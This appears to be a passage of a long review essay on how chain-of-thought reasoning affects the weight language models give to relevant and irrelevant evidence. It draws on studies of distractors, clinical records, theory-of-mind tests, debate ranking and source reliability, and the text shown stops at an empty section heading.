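Gema and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature and the predictions, not the weight of each feature. The two can differ greatly when the features are correlated with one another, as they are in this dataset. Du's *Research on the Influencing Factors of GPA Based on Multiple Linear Regression* reports the correlations for what appear to be the same 2,000 students. Study hours correlate with stress at 0.74, with physical activity at −0.49 and with sleep at 0.03. The correlation with stress is expected, since the stress levels were derived from hours of study and sleep.

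The predictions of a model that used only study hours would therefore correlate with stress at about 0.74, even though the model gave stress no weight. Correlations can also make a feature seem to lose weight when it hasn't. Suppose a model raises its prediction by one point for each standard deviation of study hours and ignores everything else, so its predictions correlate perfectly with study hours. It then starts to subtract a point for each standard deviation of stress. The weight of study hours stays the same, but their correlation with the predictions falls from 1 to 0.36, because students who study more are usually more stressed, so the penalty for stress cancels much of the credit for studying. Opus 4 may have done something like this, since in the example above it counted moderate stress as good because it was "not too high".

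Is stress actually irrelevant? On its own it correlates with grades at 0.55, and the more stressed students do better. But the correlation that remains once study hours are held fixed can be calculated from Du's figures:

(0.550 − 0.734 × 0.739) / √((1 − 0.734²) × (1 − 0.739²)) ≈ 0.02.

The same formula gives −0.04 for sleep and 0.03 for physical activity. Once a student's study hours are known, these features add almost no predictive information, at least in a linear analysis. The task is therefore much like the airline forecast, with one strong cue among several nearly uninformative ones.

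The shift toward sleep is better evidence of misweighting than the shift away from study hours. Sleep is almost unrelated to study hours, so predictions based only on study hours would hardly correlate with it. If Opus 4's predictions did correlate with sleep, some irrelevant feature must have gained weight. That feature may have been sleep. It may also have been physical activity, because active students in these records sleep less, so lowering predictions for them would favor students who sleep more. We can't tell from the correlations whether study hours also lost weight, as they would under dilution.

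The model's errors may also partly reflect the dataset. Without examples, a model has to rely on general assumptions about students, and it is reasonable to assume that sleep helps. But these records may not represent students in general very well. Du places the students mainly in India, while the prompt that Gema and colleagues used places them in Lisbon, and real people rarely account for exactly 24 hours, as these records do. Longer reasoning made Opus 4's predictions worse on this dataset, but some of the assumptions it used might hold elsewhere.

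### Counting to two

In the counting tasks, the relevant information is clear. A prompt begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In between, Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distractors, either sentences full of numbers and probabilities or pieces of code.

With the numerical distractors, Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time when it reasoned little and 85–90% when it reasoned at length. In the natural setup with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With the code distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, while o3 started lower but improved as its reasoning budget grew.

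One question mentioned a board game and a video game, a 13% probability that they were imported, and a friend who thought the total was divisible by 2. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26, which is 13 times 2. This is a clear case of misweighting, because the model used an irrelevant number to calculate its answer. Averaging would not produce this result.

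The content of the distractors mattered. When they were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every length, dropping by at most about 2 percentage points. Unlike numbers, such remarks don't look like material for a calculation. The side questions in Kelly's sports experiments likewise did harm mainly when they seemed relevant.

In another version, the trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, and models often tried to solve that puzzle instead. Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy in the controlled setup, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

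The decline did not appear on GSM-IC, an older benchmark that adds irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 each performed about equally well at every reasoning budget. But they wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, less than on the counting questions, so the result is weak evidence about very long reasoning. The distractors were also simpler than the number puzzles in the counting task.

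### Did the length cause the errors?

Sorting answers to the same question by length controls for difficulty, which matters because hard questions get both longer answers and more wrong ones. But it doesn't show that length causes errors, because an error can also make an answer longer. Suppose that in every set of five answers, two contain a mistake at the start, and the model then writes a lot while trying to make sense of it. The three shortest answers will be right and the two longest will be wrong, even if stopping earlier would not have corrected either of them.

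*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis from earlier research that short answers come from a good start and long ones from flawed reasoning that the model struggles to recover from. It also cites cases in which a model had the right answer and then abandoned it, as Opus 4 did with the two games, so stopping earlier would have helped. Both patterns probably occur, and sorting answers by length doesn't separate them.

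Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles show that sorting answers by length can be misleading about the effect of longer reasoning. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the controlled setup, according to the paper's summary, four of the nine, including Opus 4, became more accurate overall as their reasoning budgets grew. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% in the counting task calls for the same caution, because R1 showed no comparable fall when the researchers set the budget.

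Opus 4's decline on the counting task is more convincing, since it appeared in both setups. The instruction to reason longer evidently caused some of the errors here, but it might do more than lengthen the reasoning. A model told to think harder about a simple counting question may conclude that the question is harder than it looks, and a model that must use up its budget may pad. Gema and colleagues tested for padding with a prompt that gave a budget but said the model need not use all of it. The Claude models still got worse on the counting task with numerical distractors. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also got worse on the grade task, though by less than before. Forced padding therefore explains at most part of the decline.

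All nine models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the grade task on models from 2026. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) criticised such studies for relying on older reasoning models and ignoring differences between them. It divides models into those that can sustain long reasoning and benefit from it on harder problems, and those that do better with short reasoning at any difficulty. This division fits the mixed results for grades and is a reason not to assume that Opus 4's behaviour is typical.

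### Distractors in ordinary benchmarks

The counting questions are artificial. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven existing tests on subjects including document questions, mathematics, logic, social bias and customer service. Each question came in a clean version and in versions with random documents, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative". In most of the tests, the hard negative was a passage that a model had written to look relevant without helping to answer the question or changing the answer.

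All seven models in the main comparison did worse with distractors, and the paper reports losses of up to 80%. That figure overstates the typical loss because Lee and colleagues combine the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest loss, falling from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, largely because it scored 0.8 on one customer-service test. Irrelevant text still caused large losses by the ordinary average, which fell 45% for this model (from 48.5 to 26.8) and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with a reported loss of 38% for Gemini.

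They then sorted five answers per question by length, as in the natural setup. On the clean questions, longer answers were more accurate in two tests and less accurate in two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate in every test and for every model they compared. Irrelevant text thus seems to change how answer length relates to accuracy.

It is still unclear whether the longer outputs caused the drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. A misleading passage could cause both the extra writing and the errors. The amount of irrelevant text does not explain the extra writing, because longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs.

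To see whether the models were using the distractors, Lee and colleagues examined attention, which is roughly how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. When Qwen3-4B answered the counting questions from Gema and colleagues, its attention to the distractors was much higher in wrong answers than in right ones. This is suggestive, but attention isn't a cue weight because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a model might attend strongly to a sentence in order to rule it out.

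Of the remedies tested on three open models, better prompts did little, and training on example answers usually made things worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards, worked better. Rewarding only correct final answers raised Qwen3-4B's score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the useful passage while reasoning raised it to 33.4. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 41.6 to 42.3 with the answer reward alone and to 44.4 with both, so most of its gain came from the additional reward. During training with both rewards, distractors also led a shrinking share of the reasoning astray. So at least some of the harm seems to come from how models select evidence while they reason, and training can reduce it without making them stop reasoning.

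### A joke about DNA

Irrelevant details also lower accuracy in tests that don't vary the amount of reasoning. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The sentence contained a medical term from one of the wrong options, either used figuratively or applied to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 2.2% to 17.8% with the figurative sentences and by 1.3% to 17.9% with the bystander sentences.

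In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. An added sentence says that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar. In another, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that a novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o called this a hint about the virus. The conversational account of dilution predicts this kind of mistake, since exam questions rarely include a sentence for no reason. But telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, perhaps because they treated the added sentences as relevant hints.

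Because each added sentence favored a particular wrong option, this too is misweighting more than dilution. A detail that favored no option might have done less harm. The reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust, while open models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models were less robust than their counterparts. These models differ in much more than how they reason, so the experiment can't show what reasoning contributes.

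### Switching the reasoning on and off

The closest thing to a direct test is *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), which added irrelevant text to medical cases and ran the same models with reasoning off and on. The models were asked whether each case contained enough information for a decision. One of the 15 scoring systems used gives patients with an irregular heartbeat points for stroke risk and calls a score of 2 or more high. A patient of 80 with heart failure already has 2 points, so no missing information can change the verdict. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and history of stroke are unknown, could score anywhere from 1 to 4, so the missing information could change the verdict.

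The models saw two cases, one decidable and one undecidable, and had to pick the decidable one. The researchers then added a short sentence to one of the cases. The sentence was either irrelevant, such as a note about a drug allergy, or a relevant fact. Neither kind changed which case could be decided, so neither should have affected the choice. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each model favoured (plus) or avoided (minus) the case with the added sentence.

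| Model | Irrelevant sentence, reasoning off | Irrelevant sentence, reasoning on | Relevant fact, reasoning off | Relevant fact, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | 0 | +29 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −17 | −1 | +17 | +19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −36 | −10 | +27 | +19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34 | +3 | +8 | +13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19 | −4 | +14 | +18 |

Without reasoning, an irrelevant sentence made a case seem less complete, and so seemed to dilute the facts that settled it. Reasoning removed most of this effect, whereas it would have increased the effect if it spread weight over everything in the prompt. Reasoning reduced the effect of the relevant fact much less. In every model except perhaps GPT-5.5, that fact still made a case seem more complete than it was.

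Reasoning also made the models more accurate, cutting error rates on the original pairs from 34–43% to 2–20%. A model that makes few errors has little room to be swayed, which could explain GPT-5.5's small numbers. It can't explain the whole difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences, because the effect of the relevant fact grew slightly in three models while the effect of the irrelevant one shrank.

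These results can be reconciled with the decline in the counting tasks. Reasoning seems to help a model ignore a clearly irrelevant detail, such as a drug allergy or a remark about philosophy, but it helps less, and may do harm, when the detail seems like it should affect the answer. The tasks also differ in how much reasoning they require. Counting two pieces of fruit requires none, so more reasoning can only introduce mistakes, while working out whether a missing fact could change a score takes several steps.

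The irrelevant sentences in the table averaged only about eight tokens. When Watanabe and colleagues added enough irrelevant text to double or quadruple the length of a case, Opus 4.5 still tended to avoid that case even with reasoning on. The models also chose between two cases instead of giving probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a judgment moved toward the middle. No published experiment appears to have run the full classic design on language models, by asking for a probability based on strong evidence, with and without irrelevant facts, and with and without reasoning.

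## Where does step-by-step reasoning make model judgments worse, and where better?

Without that experiment, most of the evidence comes from studies that compare accuracy with and without reasoning. Accuracy can't show which cues a model relied on, but the kinds of task on which reasoning hurts may offer a hint. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain-of-thought hurts models on six psychology tasks where people do worse after thinking in words. They expected harm only where models share the human weakness. For example, words describe faces poorly whether a person or a model uses them, but a model that can reread its prompt doesn't share people's short memory.

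The researchers expected step-by-step reasoning to make judgments worse in three tasks. In one, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. In another, it saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures. In the third, it learned labels for ten vehicles over up to 15 passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. They expected no harm in spotting contradictions, judging when water in a tilted cup reaches the rim, or choosing an apartment. The table gives the results for the three models that did all six tasks, with direct answers first and chain-of-thought second.

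| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Vehicles, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Contradictions, accuracy (largest set) | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Tilted cups, accuracy | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
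| Apartments, accuracy (easiest sets) | 80% → 87% | 81% → 95% | 72% → 84% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger loss on the letter strings, 36.3 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing the reasoning model o1-preview with direct answers from GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points is a fairer measure of the effect of reasoning.

In the face task, Liu and colleagues generated the pictures so that all five candidates matched the same description on seven features, including age group, eye color and hair length. A model that describes the faces in these terms lists nondiagnostic cues, which may be why reasoning hurt accuracy. The parallel with people is loose. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a large replication found only a fraction of the original effect when people described the face immediately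 after seeing it. The models had no delay either, yet most of them lost accuracy.

The vehicle task provides better evidence about how models weigh evidence. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, three were unrelated to it, and each vehicle had its own color. After one pass with feedback, the model could look up each label by color. GPT-4o did this when it answered directly, and got everything right by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought, it stayed at about 80%, the score it would get by following the predictive feature and ignoring color. Liu and colleagues likewise suspect that reasoning led the model to look for general rules and neglect the answers already in its prompt. If so, the model relied on a fairly good cue instead of a perfect one, which is misweighting rather than dilution, since nothing suggests that the three unrelated features caused the errors.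 Looking for a rule is still a reasonable strategy, because a rule would help with a new vehicle whose color the model had never seen.

Results were less consistent in the three tasks where Liu and colleagues expected reasoning to do no harm. In the contradiction task, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from near chance to above 90% on two of the three sets of sentences, but Claude 3 Opus lost a few points on all three. Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects in these tasks in 2024, but described the effects as mixed in the version they published in 2025. Psychology still seems to be a good guide to where reasoning fails. On a conference poster, they compare their 50 results with 378 from an earlier study and find that losses were significantly more common among their own results, and larger.

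### Choosing among apartments

The apartment task is the closest of the six to a judgment based on many cues. In the original experiment, people read 48 statements about four apartments, and those who were then distracted chose better than those who deliberated, though the experiments on choosing cars cast doubt on this benefit of distraction. Liu and colleagues made the task much larger. They wrote four statements, from good to bad, for each of 80 features, and had GPT-4o rate from −5 to 5 how each statement would affect an average tenant. Each apartment had one statement per feature, and the right choice among four apartments was the one with the highest average rating.

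In the hardest sets, the best apartment led the next best by only 0.1 to 0.3 points per feature. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on these sets from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 47% to 45%, but with only 100 sets at each level, both this drop and its 7-point gain on the easiest sets could be chance. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest sets, but it often failed to give an answer after reasoning, so the drop is weak evidence that its judgment got worse.

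Reasoning generally helped models combine 80 cues, but this is weak evidence against the worry about long lists because the task could hardly have revealed dilution. Every apartment has the same number of statements, so adding the ratings and averaging them always lead to the same choice. The two rules can lead to different choices only when the lists differ in length. Suppose one apartment has two statements rated 4 and a rival has two rated 3. Adding two neutral statements to the first apartment lowers its average from 4 to 2, below the rival's 3, but leaves its total at 8, above the rival's 6. A model that averages would switch to the rival. No one seems to have run this version of the task.

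The task also has no single strong cue. When 80 features each matter a little, going through them one at a time is the right method. In the airline forecast, by contrast, only one of the four facts mattered.

### Mathematics and everything else

The 378 earlier results came from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answers from 110 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. In the papers, chain-of-thought brought an average gain of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

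Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Reasoning mainly helped with carrying it out, and a program that solved the equations did better still. This suggests why reasoning might help little with a judgment. Once the forecaster knows how much weight to give the airline's credit renewal, only trivial arithmetic remains. Still, an average gain near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. Outside mathematics and logic, they cite studies that found no improvement in essay scoring and one that found an improvement in stated confidence.

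Their study covered only prompted reasoning. Later work on reasoning models has found clear gains in an evidence-weighing task. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game with four buttons. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button, rather than any particular other button, is the biased one by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each green multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5), so one green outweighs two reds but not three.

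Guiomar and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices. One parameter measures whether early or late results count for more, and another measures how strongly the final choice follows the accumulated evidence. These parameters come much closer to measuring cue weights than accuracy does. In most reasoning models, more reasoning effort made the weights of early and late results more equal, as they should be, and made the final choice follow the evidence more closely. Models with little or no reasoning hardly did better in long games than in short ones, so they apparently made little use of the extra evidence. In one game, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low effort kept favoring the button that had looked best early on, even after the evidence favored another, but at high effort it switched to the other button.

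This is the opposite of dilution, but the game contains no irrelevant facts that could cause dilution. Also, a choice can follow the evidence more closely either because the weights have grown or because the model makes fewer random errors, and the formula doesn't separate these two causes.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models use data about individual people to predict their survey answers. Switching on reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 points. But it brought the spread of the predictions closer to that of the real answers, most visibly for Gemma 4, whose variance ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Dilution should have had the opposite effect, bunching the predictions more tightly around the middle.

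### Clinical records

The largest body of evidence for harm comes from medicine. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. They prompted each model both to answer directly and to reason step by step before answering. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 did worse. Most of the best models lost little. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 1.6 points from 44.8, and GPT-4o fell 3.5 points from 44.2. The largest losses were more than 8 points. The 13 models that improved gained 0.1 to 2.2 points.

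Some of these losses are not errors of judgment. The tasks include extracting names and dates and writing summaries, and the overall score averages accuracy with measures of entity matching and word overlap. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time with reasoning, so some models must often have failed to give one. A missing answer lowers the score but, as with Llama and the apartments, shows nothing about weights.

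To find out what went wrong, they had OpenAI's o3 check four models' written reasoning for invented claims, omitted facts and reasoning too incomplete to support the answer. The models had worked on three tasks, one predicting deaths and two diagnosing diseases. Invented claims were the most common problem in three of the models, appearing in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning texts, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Each of these models omitted facts in at most 3% of its texts, but Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, did so in 87.8% and gave incomplete reasoning in 96.8%. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged, though this doesn't show how many it missed.

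In these figures, most errors are invented information, though lost detail is a serious problem in one model. But the check had no category for misweighting, so a model could report every finding correctly, give a minor one too much influence, and still pass on all three counts. The clinician did notice cases in which the reasoning treated a patient's past condition as a current one. This is close to misweighting, because the condition was in the record but should have had less influence once it was outdated.

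Wu and colleagues also found that reasoning did less harm when it mentioned more of the medical concepts in a record. If dilution were the cause, we would expect more harm, because discussing more facts would spread the weight more thinly. This is only a correlation, and short, simple records are probably easier to cover in full, but it fits the idea that models went wrong by straying from the record.

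The study also contains evidence in favor of reasoning. Qwen3-8B can run with or without a separate thinking phase, and when the prompt asked only for the answer, it scored 40.0 with thinking and 33.9 without. Asking the thinking version to write out steps as well lowered its score to 37.1. Reasoning learned in training may therefore help with clinical text even where an added instruction to reason does harm.

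### Other people's minds, and riddles

Results for trained reasoning are less favorable in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models on three such tests. HiToM tests up to four layers of belief, such as where one character thinks another thinks an object is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. The table shows percent accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

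| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

Scores with reasoning were higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO in every pair, while results on HiToM were mixed. Gong and colleagues argue that accuracy collapses when models reason at length about hard social questions. Most of R1's errors on HiToM were in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

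A simpler explanation is that some models reached the output limit before answering. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,000 characters, near the length at which R1's errors cluster. A model cut off mid-reasoning gives no answer, however it weighs the evidence. Either explanation is consistent with Qwen3-8B's accuracy rising to 70.6%, well above its score without thinking, when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and forced it to answer.

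They also removed the list of possible answers from HiToM, which had 15 entries in one printed example. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B's without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the reasoning they examined, models often looked for ways to justify the listed options instead of working through the story. This resembles the original worry about going through every item, because most of the options are wrong and a model can find an argument for each one. But removing the list may also have shortened the reasoning enough to fit within the limit.

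Step-by-step reasoning helps slightly on commonsense riddles. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in which an obvious cue is misleading. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

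Tang also reports large effects in both directions within the 20 categories and describes them as a paradox of overthinking, but the samples are too small to support that. Each category has five questions, and the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three attempts at each question, although the text mentions ten. With three attempts, GPT-5.4's loss of 26.7 points on everyday physics is four answers out of 15. On questions that depend on the scope of a word, Opus got three fewer answers right with thinking, and GPT-5.4 got two more.

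### Argument length in debates

An experiment on judging debates gives clearer evidence about an irrelevant cue, argument length. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with those of a formula that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers it when others attack it. The formula ignores length, so length should not affect the ranking. The table shows the average correlation between the models' rankings and the formula's for online debates, first within four groups of arguments sorted by length and then for whole debates.

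| Prompt | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest | Whole debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to rank | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Three examples, no reasoning | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning with three worked examples | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

With worked examples, the models did about equally well at every length. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that the steps and examples directed the models toward the logic of the arguments. Reasoning without examples narrowed the differences between lengths less and made performance on the longest arguments worse. The worked examples showed the models how to list which arguments attack or support each other, and the formula uses that same structure.

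A model can be equally accurate at every length and still let length affect its rankings. It could rank the long arguments correctly among themselves, and the short ones too, but put every long argument above every short one. The correlation for whole debates, 0.46, is lower than in any of the four groups, so the comparisons between groups may well have been worse. Adding filler to an argument without changing its content would directly test how much weight the model gives to length.

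*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) directly varied a surface cue, how plausibly a source presented its claims. On the study's own index, switching on thinking increased the effect of presentation from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen3 32B and barely changed it in three Claude models. Impossible statistics should have been a decisive warning, but they had almost no effect on any model, with or without thinking. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't by itself lead a model to give a neglected cue its proper weight.

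### Which features of a task matter?

The best-tested task feature is whether the answer requires intermediate results. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models counted the records in a long list that belonged to a category. Thinking raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 32% to 96% and a Gemma model's from 30% to 62%. Counting is like adding up many cues of equal weight, so this result fits the gains on apartments.

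The effect of reasoning also depends on the form of the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that many models still write out some reasoning when their thinking mode is off. Strict instructions to give only the answer lowered accuracy by about 15 points on open-ended questions but left it near 85% on yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no verdicts, such as those of safety classifiers, may therefore gain less from reasoning.

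Worked examples also helped in the debate experiments, and examples of other students helped Opus 4 predict grades. In both cases, though, the models may only have copied from the examples.

The effect of reasoning is less clear when direct answers are already good. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that on simple operations with letters, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 0.899 to 0.819 when the prompt included one example, and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's. A high starting score leaves more room to fall than to rise, but it doesn't reliably predict harm, since Wu and colleagues found that the models with the best direct answers lost the least from reasoning.

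The other proposed features are conjectures. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps with computation and can hurt with pattern recognition, because reasoning models did better on four of six benchmarks but worse on LogiQA2 (54.1% against 58.4%). *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding, suggests that the effect depends on how ambiguous the text is. Thinking lowered the accuracy of three Qwen models by 1.5 to 2.5 points on questions about beliefs, which the text tends to state openly, and helped more where the text was unclear. Both explanations came after the results, and the tasks they compare differ in many other ways.

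Liu and colleagues made their predictions in advance, which is a stronger test, but they used only one task for each proposed cause. Changing a single feature of one task could isolate a cause. For example, if reasoning hurts performance on the vehicle task because a tempting rule competes with the colors, the harm should disappear when the rule holds for only half of the vehicles instead of 80%. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why such tests are needed. It started from the idea that implicit bias depends on the same kind of statistical learning as the letter-string task, but found important limits to that account.

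## How can written reasoning change the weight a model gives to evidence?

Even a well-controlled comparison of tasks does not show how written reasoning affects the answer. A fact may have no effect on the answer until someone writes it out. The model may treat written steps as further evidence, even when they add nothing to the facts. It may settle on one line of argument and lose its initial uncertainty. Or it may already weigh the evidence wrongly before it writes anything, in which case the error is wrongly attributed to the reasoning. Researchers have tested each possibility, though often with text that they or another model had written.

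### A cue that the model recognizes but does not use

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two conflicting sources, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. With only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The better source's report has a ratio of 7 (7/8 divided by 1/8). A Bayesian would always follow the better source if there were no other evidence. The table gives results from the 300 most tightly controlled of the 500 scenarios.

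| Model | Named the better source when asked | Shift in choices when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

The models at the bottom of the table did use other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or the same one, and Qwen3.8-27B's shifted by 44 points depending on when the reported events happened. A shift of zero also doesn't prove that a cue has no weight, because the models had to choose one of two answers and a weak cue may never be enough to change the choice. Measuring the probability of each answer would have revealed smaller effects.

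Perhaps Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source but not how much better it was. In a follow-up, it reported both track records correctly only 36% of the time, and it almost always failed to identify equal records as equal. But GPT-5.4 got about 95% of the individual counts right and still made little use of them, so poor reading can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues asked about the better source in a separate conversation, so no model could see its answer to that question when it made its choice. To test whether having the information written down at that point would help, the researchers inserted text just before the final question for three Qwen models. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another listed them in a ledger organized by source. A third added a weighting rule to the ledger. Under this rule, the model was to consider each source's reliability,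 the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events, and not to let the order of the text decide. The rule did not specify which answer to choose. For comparison, a fourth version inserted irrelevant text about as long as the ledger. The table shows how many points the models' choices shifted when the records were swapped, across all 500 scenarios.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
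|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

In the two larger models, restating the facts gave a valid cue more influence, although it added no new information. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no reliable further difference. Adding a rule that named reliability as something to consider added 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. The models may simply have been following that instruction, but the weight they gave the evidence did change. Nobody tested the rule without the ledger, so it is unclear whether the rule needs the restated facts to work.

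Restating the facts also made the models give less weight to whether two agreeing reports had separate origins. This difference shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 59 points before the restatement and by 45 points after it. In Qwen3.6-27B, the effect fell from 29 points to 15. Restatement therefore increased the influence of one valid cue and reduced that of another, even though the text had repeated both. Adding the rule to the ledger raised the effect of separate origins above its original level in both models.

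The irrelevant text comes close to a test of dilution. It cut the already small effect of the track records to almost nothing, as dilution would. But it increased the effects of two other valid cues (separate origins and the timing of events) in both larger models. If irrelevant text diluted evidence in general, all three effects should have shrunk.

The order of the two reports should not have mattered, but Qwen3.5-27B tended to favor whichever came last, and reversing the order shifted its choices by 42 points. The irrelevant text reduced the shift to 16 points, perhaps because it separated the last report from the question, and restating the facts reduced it to 7. But in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, every kind of added text made the order matter more.

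These results suggest that written reasoning could give good evidence more weight, but the experimental conditions were favorable because the researchers chose which facts to repeat and repeated them accurately. The models had their reasoning switched off and replied with a single letter. A model writing its own chain-of-thought has to choose what to repeat. If it were told to comment on every fact about the airline in a scratchpad, it would repeat the color of the planes as well as the credit renewal.

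### Written steps as evidence

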